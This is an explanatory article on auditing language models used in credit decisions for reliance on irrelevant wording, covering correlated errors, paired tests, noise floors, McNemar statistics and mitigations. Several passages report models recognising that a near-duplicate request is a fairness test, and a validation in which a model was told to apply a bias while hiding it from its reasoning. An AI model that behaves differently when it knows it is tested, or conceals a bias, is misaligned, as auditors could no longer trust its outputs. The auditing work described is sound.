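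Different language models make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, which 71 models answered, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

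Models had more errors in common if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. A lender that switches to a more accurate model may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of the remaining ones with its competitors.

The researchers also simulated hiring, using 20 models, 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions. Each firm in a simulated market had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview from any firm. When each firm used a language model picked at random from the 20, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have picked the same people.

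Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the 20% isn't a rate of wrongful rejection. In a second simulation, where each firm had one vacancy, applicants who got a job ended up with employers they liked better when all firms used the same model. The best candidates could take only one job each, which left the other vacancies for someone else. But a lender with a fixed risk threshold has no vacancies to fill, so refused borrowers may not benefit in the same way.

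It isn't clear to what extent lenders' models respond to the same spurious cues. In the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, the three models with a listed preference for proficient English all came from Google, which fits the finding about models from the same company. But the list leaves out cues a model often mentioned, so other models may share the preference. Some effects, such as those of race and list order, also differed in direction between models, so a cue that leads one lender to refuse an applicant might help that applicant at another.

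An October 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), by Maryam Farboodi, Péter Kondor and Pablo Kurlat, models how shared errors could affect a whole credit market. The model is theoretical and uses no data on actual lenders. According to Market Business News, it compares lenders that misjudge the same applicants with equally accurate lenders whose errors are independent.

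Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025), in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, set out what appears to be an earlier version of the model. Each borrower is either good or bad and has an opacity, ω, between 0 and 1, which measures how hard it is to tell. Each lender has a screening precision, α. A lender recognises a good borrower if

ω < β + α(1 − β)

where β sets the balance between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. If β is 0.5, a lender with a precision of 0.2 recognises good borrowers with an opacity below 0.6, and one with a precision of 0.6 recognises those below 0.8. A good borrower with an opacity of 0.7 can therefore get a loan from the more precise lender, but both will turn down one with an opacity of 0.9. Every mistake that the more precise lender makes, the less precise one makes too.

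Borrowers apply to the cheapest lender first and move on if it refuses them. When lenders share errors of this kind, the market splits into three parts. Lenders with basic screening offer a single low rate to borrowers who are easy to assess. Lenders that spend more on screening charge higher rates to good borrowers who are harder to assess. The remaining borrowers go to lenders that charge the highest rate and mostly don't screen at all. When lenders' errors are independent, rates rise steadily, and the lenders with the highest rates screen most precisely.

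Market Business News reports that everyone eventually gets a loan in the main version of the October model, so the harm comes from the interest rates borrowers pay. Shared errors can lower the rate charged by lenders of a given skill but move more borrowers to expensive lenders, so the average borrower may pay more. Better technology lowers rates for the borrowers who are hardest to assess if it makes them cheaper to screen, but it can raise their rates if it mainly improves the screening of borrowers who were already fairly easy to assess.

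Farboodi and colleagues treat opacity as a fixed trait of the borrower. Irrelevant wording could have a similar effect if many lenders' models treated it as a sign of risk, because a reliable borrower would look risky to one lender after another. They also assume that good borrowers repay whatever rate they are charged. In practice, some borrowers refused by cheaper lenders because of their wording might default under the higher payments of a more expensive loan. The lender's records would then correctly show those defaults alongside that wording.

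## How can a lender test for spurious cues?

A lender can look for spurious cues by running paired tests on its own model. Each test gives the model two versions of an application that differ only in irrelevant wording, and the lender counts how often the decision changes. Most of the effort goes into choosing the wording, keeping the facts the same in both versions, and separating real effects from noise.

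### Choosing the cues in advance

The lender starts with its written list of wording that must not affect decisions and turns each entry into a comparison, such as a formal letter against a casual one with the same figures. The experiments on style, identity, prestige, past decisions and layout suggest many cues to test, and the lender's own files will suggest others, because they contain templates and stock phrases that no outside researcher has tested.

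Before running the test, the lender should also record how many pairs it will use, which statistical test it will apply, and the largest effect it will accept, for example a net effect of one percentage point. Someone who chooses these after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. Priest recorded five such plans before collecting the data they covered, and ran the main analysis once on the complaints held back for it. Priest set the limits for calling a gap small after seeing the results, and so treats them only as rough benchmarks.

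### Writing the pairs and checking the facts

Software can produce some pairs by swapping a name or changing the layout. To change the style, a person or a language model has to rewrite the text, and the rewrite can change more than the lender intended. For some cues, it may be impossible to make a pair that differs only in the cue. When Arcuschin and colleagues tried to vary the length of résumés, the short versions lost accomplishments and details of past jobs, so a preference for the long versions could have been reasonable. A lender testing the length of cover letters would have the same difficulty.

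The rewriting also adds randomness. Arcuschin and colleagues generated the same hiring pairs three times, and their estimates for one gender cue were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 percentage points. Priest measured this problem with Jev, the system that returns a probability for each remedy. The table shows how much probability, on average, had to move between remedies to turn one answer into the other.

| What differed between the two texts | Average difference |
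|---|---|
| Nothing (same text scored twice) | 0.021 |
| Order of the answer options | 0.058 |
| Rewriting model, same style | 0.091 |
| Rewriting model and style | 0.092 |

Two rewrites in the same style differed almost as much as the first and last rows, so the gap between those rows is weak evidence that style matters a great deal. To test formality, a lender should get two formal and two casual versions of each letter from different rewriting tools. If decisions differ between the two formal versions as often as they differ between formal and casual ones, formality isn't the main cause of the flips.

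The lender should next check that each rewrite kept the original facts. Software can compare amounts and dates exactly, and language models can look for subtler changes. Priest first tested two language models as checkers on texts with deliberately altered facts, requiring each to catch at least 80%, and they caught 99% and 98%. On ordinary rewrites, though, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, at 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Catching planted errors is evidently easier than judging whether a small change of emphasis matters. People should therefore also read a sample of the pairs, without knowing where the lending model's decision changed. If they read only the pairs where it changed, they will tend to discard evidence against the model.

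The lender should send each version to the model in a separate request, because a model that sees near-copies side by side may recognise the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) showed five models four copies of a hiring, lending or medical triage file together, with only the person's name changed. The models ranked the copies equal every time. When asked later what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the files also differed in quality. The equal rankings don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they also ranked copies equal when only a hobby differed, and the instructions allowed ties.

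A lender should also test every application in both versions. In one check, Vohra and Ravikiran changed the instructions and gave the models only some of the hiring files. Candidates with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale. But the files with those names happened to be weaker, and the gap shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same files.

### Measuring the noise floor

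To measure the noise floor, the lender runs unchanged applications several times and counts how often two runs disagree. If the model approves an application in k of R runs, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is

k(R − k) / [R(R − 1)/2]

If a model approves an application in 8 of 10 runs, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of runs have different decisions, or 36%. The noise floor is the average of this percentage over all applications.

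Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model's decision changes when the same case is rerun. They ran 16 invented medical cases ten times each, and their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. This rate, the model's floor, was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about prescribing controlled drugs, for which the model had no written criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the model's size nor its developer predicted it. A first attempt with only four cases had given 13.6% for the main model and wrongly suggested that two of the six decisions never changed. A lender should therefore use at least a few hundred files and measure the floor for its own model and type of decision.

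The test must use the same model settings as live decisions. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. At zero, three of four models on the researchers' own computer gave the same answer every time, but a model accessed through an outside provider still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a likely reason. Providers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. A tiny difference in rounding can then change which word is most likely.

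It is tempting to pass any cue whose flip rate is no higher than the floor, but Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a mistake. Suppose the model approves an application with probability p without the cue and q with it. The chance that the two decisions differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The first part on the right is the noise floor, averaged over the two versions. The cue adds only the square of its effect, so a cue that raises the chance of approval from 50% to 60% adds just 0.01 to the flip rate.

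In 1,000 applications of this kind, the model's decisions would differ between the two versions about 500 times, and between two runs on the original text also about 500 times. The flip rate would therefore not reveal the cue's effect, even though about 300 applicants would be approved only with the cue and 200 only without it, a net rise of 10 percentage points in the approval rate. Basu and Chakraborty test whether a cue's flip rate exceeds 5%. For these applications, that test would flag every cue, even a harmless one, because noise alone changes about half the decisions. With a more consistent model, it would miss a cue that flipped 4% of decisions, all in the same direction.

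The lender should also measure the noise in the approval rate. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that ran every original question twice. The share of each choice moved by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points between the two runs. Adding one short sentence moved it by 12.3 to 17.7 points, so noise could explain little of that effect.

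### Positive controls

A model that ignored most of the file would pass every test for spurious cues. The lender can check for this by changing a fact that should matter. In one pair from Arcuschin and colleagues, the two applications differ only in debt-to-income ratio, which is 12.4% in one and 39.6% in the other. If such a change barely affects approvals, a low flip rate for wording may only show that the model ignores most of the file.

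A change this large shows that the model uses the figures, but not that the test could detect an effect of two percentage points. To check that, the lender can add a known effect to a copy of its results. For example, with decisions on 2,500 pairs, it could change 50 randomly chosen approvals of casual letters to denials and see whether the analysis finds the extra two points.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The confidence interval for the smaller disparity included zero, so the test could not reliably detect effects that small.

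The researchers' lending results have similar limits. An applicant's name had no significant effect on loan approvals, ratings or rankings. The ratings were precise enough to exclude an effect as large as one reported earlier for charitable aid, but the rankings could have missed a penalty about twice as large as the one the researchers wanted to rule out. All the loan results rest on only 12 basic credit files.

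### Counting flips in each direction

Suppose a lender tests formality on 2,500 pairs and gets these invented results.

| | Casual version approved | Casual version denied |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal version approved** | 1,500 | 110 |
| **Formal version denied** | 50 | 840 |

The flip rate is (110 + 50)/2,500 = 6.4%. The net effect is (110 − 50)/2,500 = 2.4 percentage points in favour of formal letters.

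McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean in one direction more than chance would explain. It uses only the 160 pairs that flipped. If formality made no difference, each flip would be like a coin toss, and about 80 would favour each version. The standard deviation would be √160/2, or 6.3, so 110 is 4.7 standard deviations above 80. The test statistic is the square of that number, and a simpler formula gives it directly:

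(110 − 50)² / (110 + 50) = 22.5

For a single cue, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 22.5 or more would occur by chance about twice in a million tests. The formula becomes unreliable with fewer than about 25 flips, so the lender should then calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

Analyzing the letters as pairs gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 3.4 points for the net effect. If the lender treated the formal and casual letters as two unrelated groups, with approval rates of 64.4% and 62.0%, the interval would run from −0.3 to 5.1 and the effect would not be significant. Running each pair ten times and counting 25,000 pairs would overstate the precision, because repeated runs reduce the noise for each application but don't add applicants.

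Now suppose the 160 flips split evenly, with 80 in each direction. The flip rate is still 6.4%, but the net effect and McNemar's statistic are both zero. The confidence interval runs from about −1 to +1 percentage point, so the lender can conclude that formality has little effect on the overall approval rate.

That doesn't mean the model's decisions are sound. If the noise floor for both versions is 3%, the other 3.4% of pairs flipped because of the rewriting. By the formula for the flip rate, the average of (q − p)² is then 0.034, so the rewriting typically moved an applicant's chance of approval by about 18 percentage points (the square root of 0.034), up for some and down for others. The lender should therefore report the flip rate, the noise floor and the net effect together.

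### Allowing for the number of cues

If a lender tests 40 harmless cues at the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each cue then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which raises the required McNemar statistic from 3.84 to 10.4. With 160 flips, a split of 100 to 60 gives 10.0 and narrowly fails, while the split of 110 to 50 gives 22.5 and passes.

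A stricter threshold also makes real effects easier to miss. The smallest net effect that the test will detect 80% of the time is roughly

(z + 0.84) × √(flip rate / number of pairs)

where z is 1.96 for one cue and 3.23 for 40. With 2,500 pairs and a flip rate of 6.4%, the smallest detectable effect rises from 1.4 to 2.1 points. A lender that wants to detect an effect of one point while testing 40 cues would need about 10,600 pairs for each.

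Basu and Chakraborty, and Vohra and Ravikiran, used a less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cues. A lender could use it for a first screening and then retest the flagged cues on new applications. The retest would also give a fairer estimate of each effect, because cues are often flagged partly by chance.

If a test of 300 pairs produces no flips, the lender can say with 95% confidence only that the true flip rate is below about 1%. This is because, if the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no flips would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. In 100,000 applications, that could still mean up to about 1,000 changed decisions.

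Small samples are even less reliable for showing that a flip rate exceeds a floor of 5%. With 50 pairs, a lender would need at least six flips to show this. A cue that flips 10% of decisions would produce six or more only 38% of the time, compared with the 80% that Basu and Chakraborty give for this sample size.

### Oversampling borderline applications

A random sample of past files may contain few borderline applications. Suppose they make up 10% of a lender's files, and a cue changes 30% of them from denial to approval and 10% from approval to denial. If decisions on all other files stay the same, the cue raises the approval rate by 20 percentage points among borderline applications but only 2 points overall.

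A random sample of 1,000 pairs would include about 100 borderline ones, with 30 flips in one direction and 10 in the other. McNemar's statistic would be 10.0, just below the significance threshold for testing 40 cues. If the lender instead tested 500 borderline pairs and 500 others, it would expect 150 flips in one direction and 50 in the other, and the statistic would be 50.

The lender should then report the two groups separately. To estimate the overall effect, the lender has to weight each group by its share of real applications, which gives 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 points. A simple average over this sample would give a net effect of 10 points, five times the true figure.

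Bowen and colleagues found wider racial gaps for riskier mortgages, which supports this approach. When Cook and Kazinnik varied the credit score from 500 to 850, they found the widest gaps near the cut-offs for fair and good credit and at the lowest scores.

A lender can find borderline applications by running each original file several times and picking those with mixed decisions. It should then run them again for the test itself, because some will have looked borderline by chance. If the model reports a probability for its answer, the lender can use that instead. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the computing differences behind run-to-run variation significantly affect probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but have a negligible effect near 0 or 1. Noise is therefore also concentrated in borderline files, so the lender should measure a separate noise floor for them. In the medical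 experiment, all the noise came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, while the other 75 got the same answer in all ten runs.

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a decision's closeness to the threshold predicted whether it would flip, with a ROC-AUC of 0.883. But many close decisions had nothing to do with a protected characteristic, so closeness alone is not a sign of bias.

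### Searching for cues automatically

People tend to list the cues they already suspect. To find others, Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search, which included the loan tests described earlier. The search works in these steps.

1. **Clustering:** Software sorts the applications into ten groups with similar content and picks three from each.
2. **Proposing cues:** A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests features that a biased person might use without admitting it. It doesn't see any decisions by the model under test. For each cue, it also explains how to strengthen and weaken it.
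3. **Writing pairs:** A second model writes the two versions, and a third removes cues whose versions differ in other important ways.
4. **First check of cited reasons:** The model under test decides the original applications. The software drops any cue that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
5. **Staged testing:** The model decides pairs based on 20 applications from each group, and the number doubles at each later stage.
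6. **Second check of cited reasons:** At each stage, the software drops cues that the model cites in more than 30% of the flipped cases. It applies McNemar's test to the others, with a Bonferroni correction.
7. **Early stopping:** The software stops testing a cue once the evidence is very strong or the chance of a significant result is very low.

Testing 40 cues on 2,500 pairs each takes 200,000 decisions, so stopping early can save a lot of money. But checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, so the threshold for significance is much higher at first. It equals the final threshold divided by the share of applications used so far. With a final threshold of 10.4, a cue needs a statistic of about 20.8 halfway through and 41.7 after a quarter. The software also drops a cue if, after at least 25 flips, its simulated chance of reaching significance is below 1%. These rules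 cut the number of model calls by about a third.

The search produced 256 cues on the loan task. Removing duplicates and badly written pairs left 152. For GPT-4.1, the first check of cited reasons removed 70 of these and the second removed 59. Another 21 had no significant effect, which left two, both about gender.

To validate the search, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B deliberate biases based on 20 cues. In 40 tests, they told the model to follow a bias but keep it out of its written reasoning. The search found 34 of these biases and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because the software that checks for cited reasons wrongly counted related words in ordinary financial reasoning as an admission. In another 40 tests, they told the model to state its bias openly, and the search correctly excluded all 40.

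This validation was fairly easy in two respects. The secret instructions told the model to always approve one version and reject the other, while the natural effects on loans were between 1.5 and 6 points. The 20 cues also came from those the search had already proposed. The results therefore don't show how often the search would detect a weak bias or propose an unfamiliar cue.

The search tests only the cues that the language model proposes after reading 30 applications. A stock phrase used at one branch might not appear in any of them, or the model might not list it because it looks ordinary. Lenders can add their own cues to the list and should repeat the search on different samples of files.

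The search also misses some cues that a lender needs to find, because it drops any that appear in the model's stated reasons. Refusing someone because of their religion is no better when the model's explanation mentions it. A lender should therefore skip both checks of cited reasons for any wording on its list. It should also record the flip rate for every cue, because McNemar's test will not detect one that changes many decisions equally in both directions.

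### Repeating the test and monitoring live decisions

A test result applies only to the model, prompt, settings and file format that the lender tested. The lender should repeat the test whenever one of these changes, including when a supplier updates the model or the software starts adding past cases to the file. Some changes will be harmless, but the lender can learn this only by testing. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring tests, the results hardly changed when the models returned their decisions through a software function instead of plain text.

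Between full tests, the lender can use a fixed set of pairs as a quick check. The set should include borderline applications, positive controls and any cues that caused trouble before. The lender can run it every week, because an outside provider may change its system without announcing it. Over 400 calls to the hosted model, Bellibatlu and colleagues received 48 different codes identifying the provider's system configuration.

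A lender comparing an old model with a new one should run both on the same day, in mixed order, so that other changes affect them equally. Priest did this with original and rewritten complaints, and also compared the new decisions with earlier ones on identical text and found that the average remedy had not changed.

Live applications need their own check because real applicants may write in ways the test pairs don't cover. Each month, the lender can draw a random sample of recent files, rewrite the free text in plain, neutral language, and run the neutral version once and the original twice. The two runs of the original show how much the output varies when the wording stays the same. The live decision is not a good comparison if the model has changed since that decision.

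The lender should break the results down by how the applicant wrote, because opposite effects can cancel out.

| Original letter | Approved only with neutral wording | Approved only with original wording | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 18 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Formal | 8 | 20 | 5.1 |
| All | 26 | 26 | 0.0 |

The model is favouring formal letters and penalizing casual ones, and the two effects cancel out in the total. Both groups exceed 5.0, the corrected threshold for two tests. One month's sample can detect only fairly large effects, so the lender should also combine samples from several months.

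Neutral rewriting can also change the facts of an application. At least one of Priest's two checkers flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of the neutral versions, compared with 13.2% of the versions in different styles. The neutral versions also kept some of the original style's vocabulary, so this check may underestimate the effect of wording. When the model rejects the original application but approves the neutral version, a person should review the original file before the refusal stands.

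The list of cues also needs updating, because applicants adopt new writing tools and branches adopt new templates. Running the automated search on recent files every few months could reveal wording that did not appear in older files.

### What paired tests cannot find

A paired test covers only the wording someone chose to change. It can also miss cues that matter only in combination. Forty cues form 780 pairs, so a lender can test only a few of the combinations.

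The test doesn't show which of two different decisions was right, or whether two identical decisions were both wrong. If both versions of a letter contain a branch's stock phrase, the model may refuse both because of it, and a test that varies only the formality will show no change in the decision. To judge accuracy, the lender needs repayment outcomes, which it doesn't have for the people it refused.

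Changing a name or a label also leaves the rest of the file the same. If an applicant's address or employer serves as a proxy for race, both versions contain that proxy. The model can then treat the two names identically and still refuse one group more often because of it. To detect this, the lender has to compare real decisions across groups and account for differences in credit risk.

A test of approvals can also miss harm in other outputs. A model that drafts memos might recommend approval for both versions but describe one applicant less favourably, which could sway the person who decides. The lender should therefore test whatever output its staff or software use, such as the risk rating or the list of concerns in the memo. Even then, a model may have a bias that does not show in its outputs, which is why Tripathy and Buckmann also examined models' internal workings on 1,500 pairs of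 mortgage applications.

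## What reduces a model's reliance on irrelevant text?

A lender that finds irrelevant wording affecting a model's decisions can change the model's instructions, the text it receives, its role in the decision, or the model itself. Researchers have tried all four, mostly to reduce gaps linked to race, gender or writing style. Each method reduced an effect in at least one model, but most also failed or made the effect worse in another.

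### Instructing the model to be unbiased

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bowen and colleagues repeated the mortgage experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo favoured white applicants, but added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before the questions about approval and interest rate. They compared 6,000 answers with this instruction to 6,000 without it. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points, with the largest reductions for applicants with low credit scores.

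The remaining 14 basis points would still add more than $10,000 in interest to a 30-year loan of $334,000. Bowen and colleagues don't claim their wording would suit every use. They tested it on one model, with the applicant's race stated in its own field. A separate field is probably the easiest case, because the prompt shows exactly what to disregard.

Cook and Kazinnik argue that such an instruction may mask bias without removing it. They compare it to asking a supplier for goods labelled "defect-free" without inspecting the factory. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from how strongly race registers inside the models, not from a test of the instruction. If the instruction did make every decision equal, bias inside the model would not affect applicants. The warning matters if the racial gap in decisions can return when another part of the prompt changes.

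A lender's own description of the model's role can act as a spurious cue. Cook and Kazinnik described the model Mistral v0.3 as a white, Black or Latino loan officer. With a short prompt that stated the applicant's race, the model charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants when described as white, 37 less when described as Black, and 1 more when described as Latino. With fuller financial details, it charged Black applicants 14, 7 and 9 basis points more, respectively.

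The clearest evidence that a gap can return comes from hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With these instructions, all four open models tested had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points in a simple test. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates by 11 points under the same instructions.

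GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction helped push the models toward Black candidates. Because the gaps changed with other parts of the prompt, a lender should test an instruction inside the full prompt it plans to use, including its lending policy and approval targets.

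An instruction can also change decisions for everyone. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two additions to a hiring prompt, a request for reasons and a statement encouraging diversity. Neither reduced gender gaps consistently, and asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. A lender should therefore check how an instruction affects its overall approval rate as well as the gap between groups.

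### Letting a written rule decide

Structured extraction limits how a stray phrase can affect a decision, because the model only fills in fixed data fields and ordinary software applies a written rule to them. Basu and Chakraborty included such a design in ICE-Guard, their test of name, prestige and framing swaps. For loans, the model describes the loan's purpose and records credit as good, fair or poor, employment as stable or unstable, and the debt-to-income ratio as low, medium or high. The rule gives two points for good credit, one for stable employment and one for a low debt-to-income ratio, and it approves any application with at least two points.

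The invented van buyer from earlier has a credit score of 680 and a debt-to-income ratio of 12%. If the letter adds that the applicant has worked for three delivery firms in two years without a gap, the model might record fair credit, stable employment and low debt, which gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 points and an approval. A sentence about a football club has no field of its own, so it can't affect the decision unless it changes how the model fills in another field.

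The employment field is the weak point. Three employers in two years could count as stable because the applicant was never out of work, or as unstable because no job lasted long. If a casually worded letter leads the model to classify the employment as unstable, the result changes.

| Field | Formal letter | Casual letter |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Fair, 0 points | Fair, 0 points |
| Employment | Stable, 1 point | Unstable, 0 points |
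| Debt-to-income ratio | Low, 1 point | Low, 1 point |
| Decision | 2 points, approve | 1 point, deny |

The rule worked as written both times, but the cue affected its input through a field that requires the model's judgement. The lender can reduce this risk by asking the model for facts, such as the number of employers and the months without work, and letting the rule decide what counts as stable. The lender should also ask for the numerical credit score, since the model could call 680 either fair or good. Paired tests can then compare each field between the two versions to show which fields a cue changes, even when the final decision stays the same.

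Basu and Chakraborty compared flip rates for nine models when the models decided directly and when they only filled in fields. The rates cover all ten kinds of decision in their test, including loans.

| Model | Direct decision | Structured extraction | Change in flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% | −100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% | −96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% | −72% |
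| Qwen3 32B | 7.7% | 2.5% | −68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% | −49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% | −40% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.7% | 4.1% | −28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% | +68% |

With extraction, the flip rate fell by a median of 49%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that GPT-5.2 got worse because it filled in the fields inconsistently. Chance may also have contributed, since the 3.7% comes from only 11 flips in 300 pairs and the true rate without extraction could be as high as about 6.4%.

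The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reducing the effect of a cue and how much came from reducing random variation. Sorting answers into a few broad categories can remove both, and most of the direct flip rates were already close to the researchers' noise floor of about 5%.

Results also depended on the kind of decision. In hiring, swapping the prestige of a credential flipped 10.9% of direct decisions and none of those made with extraction. In university admissions, extraction seems to have made models more sensitive to irrelevant wording. Prestige and framing swaps flipped less than 1% of direct decisions, but 12.2% and 16.3% respectively with extraction. The direct and extraction figures cover slightly different groups of models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise. One of the admissions fields was the applicant's fit with the programme, which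 is even more open to interpretation than stable employment.

Basu and Chakraborty also tried repairing leaks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they traced the five remaining flips in 300 pairs to the fields for a company's fundamentals and for context. Rewording the instructions for filling in those fields reduced the flips from five to four.

A rule with a low flip rate can also still make bad decisions. The example rule approves anyone with good credit, even if they have no stable job and high debts, and it treats fair and poor credit the same. Basu and Chakraborty used it to show the method and did not measure its accuracy. The rule would also ignore "My hours will be cut in half in March" unless the model recorded that as unstable employment. A lender needs a field for expected changes in income, and positive controls to check that the model fills it in.

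Structured extraction is easier to check than an instruction to be unbiased. Staff can compare extracted facts such as "three employers, no months out of work" with the file, but no one can tell from a single decision whether a model followed the instruction.

### Rewriting every text in one style

A lender that wants the model to consider the whole letter can first have another model rewrite every letter in the same style. Priest tested this on 500 consumer complaints, each written in 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every version in plain, neutral and polite language, with events in chronological order. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then chose a remedy for each rewritten text.

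For GPT-4o-mini, the gap between college-educated and high-school styles fell by 94% and the gap between high and low socioeconomic status by 87%, measured on a scale where no action counts as 0, a non-monetary fix as 1 and money as 2. The gaps in the rate of monetary remedies fell proportionally less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. When Priest repeated the comparison on 100 complaints with all decisions made on the same day, the estimates were too imprecise to confirm either reduction.

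Jev responded differently to the same rewrites. It slightly favoured older and college-educated styles before the rewriting, and younger and high-school styles by almost as much afterwards. A lender therefore can't choose a rewriting tool based on its results with another decision model. Rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and averaging the results brought Jev's gaps close to zero.

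Priest found no clear fall in how much either system's decisions varied across the 36 versions of a complaint. One likely reason is that the standard version is itself a new paraphrase, so two letters that start with different wording still end up worded differently, even if both are now polite and neutral. A majority vote across three standard styles only slightly lowered the chance that two versions got different monetary decisions, from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev.

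The rewriting preserved the models' response to important facts. The difference in their responses to complaints with a documented bank error and complaints where the customer was at fault stayed at 96% to 102% of its original size. However, some rewrites changed individual facts, and the rewrites were on average less emotional than the originals. Removing emotion can remove useful information, because distress may show that a customer is vulnerable. Priest recommends using the rewritten version only for the automated decision and keeping the original in the record.

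For loans, this method might reduce a model's consistent preference for formal letters, but it would do little for an applicant whose result depends on small differences in phrasing. It requires one extra model call per letter, about as large as the call that makes the decision.

### Hiding names and replacing details

Software can also remove a name or a race field before the model receives the file. This works well when the rest of the file doesn't reveal the same information. When Bowen and colleagues left race out of the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in interest rates largely disappeared for borrowers with similar credit risk. The prompt contained mostly figures, so it offered few other clues to race.

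Other details in a file can suggest an applicant's race even after the name is removed. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a university's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The universities may also differ in prestige, but a later step in the experiment, described below, suggests that race is at least part of the reason. Credit files contain similar proxies in addresses, employers and bank transactions. Removing all of them would also remove information that a lender needs, such as whether the employer exists.

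Details that the decision doesn't need, such as loan identification numbers, are still worth masking. The lender should keep names and any lawfully collected data on race in a separate record, because it needs them to check whether approval rates differ between groups.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, use more thorough masking during training. A separate model replaces the events in each problem, such as "husbands set the alarm", with randomly chosen capital letters. The model being trained can't use what it already associates with husbands or alarms, so it has to learn the logic that connects the letters. New problems go through the same replacement before the trained model receives them. After training on 100 examples, models with about 3 billion parameters outperformed larger ones on tests of logic and causal reasoning.

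Gui and Ji did not test credit decisions, and the method would be hard to transfer. Replacing events with letters doesn't change the answer to a logic puzzle, but in a loan application it would remove evidence, because "I lost my job" and "I changed my phone number" must lead to different conclusions. A lender could replace only details it has already judged irrelevant, such as the name of the branch that wrote the file. Gui and Ji also cite a theoretical result that a model can't separate spurious patterns from causal ones without extra information. A lender's written list of irrelevant wording is one source of that information.

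### Equal decisions with a hidden difference

A model that passes the paired test, with or without a fix, may still associate the cue with credit risk but suppress the association's effect on its answers. Tripathy and Buckmann examined this possibility with 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically white or typically Black name.

Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% with Black names. The decision differed between the two names in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, so any average effect of the names was small.

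Gemma 3 12B processes text in 48 steps, called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers that the next one uses. Tripathy and Buckmann then examined these numbers. At each layer, they subtracted the numbers for each white-name application from those for its Black-name partner and averaged the result over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The model evidently distinguished the two groups of names for most of the calculation, even though its decisions were almost identical.

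A difference like this could be harmless. To find out whether it could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by as much as 40 and added it back while the model was processing an application:

new state = original state + strength × average difference

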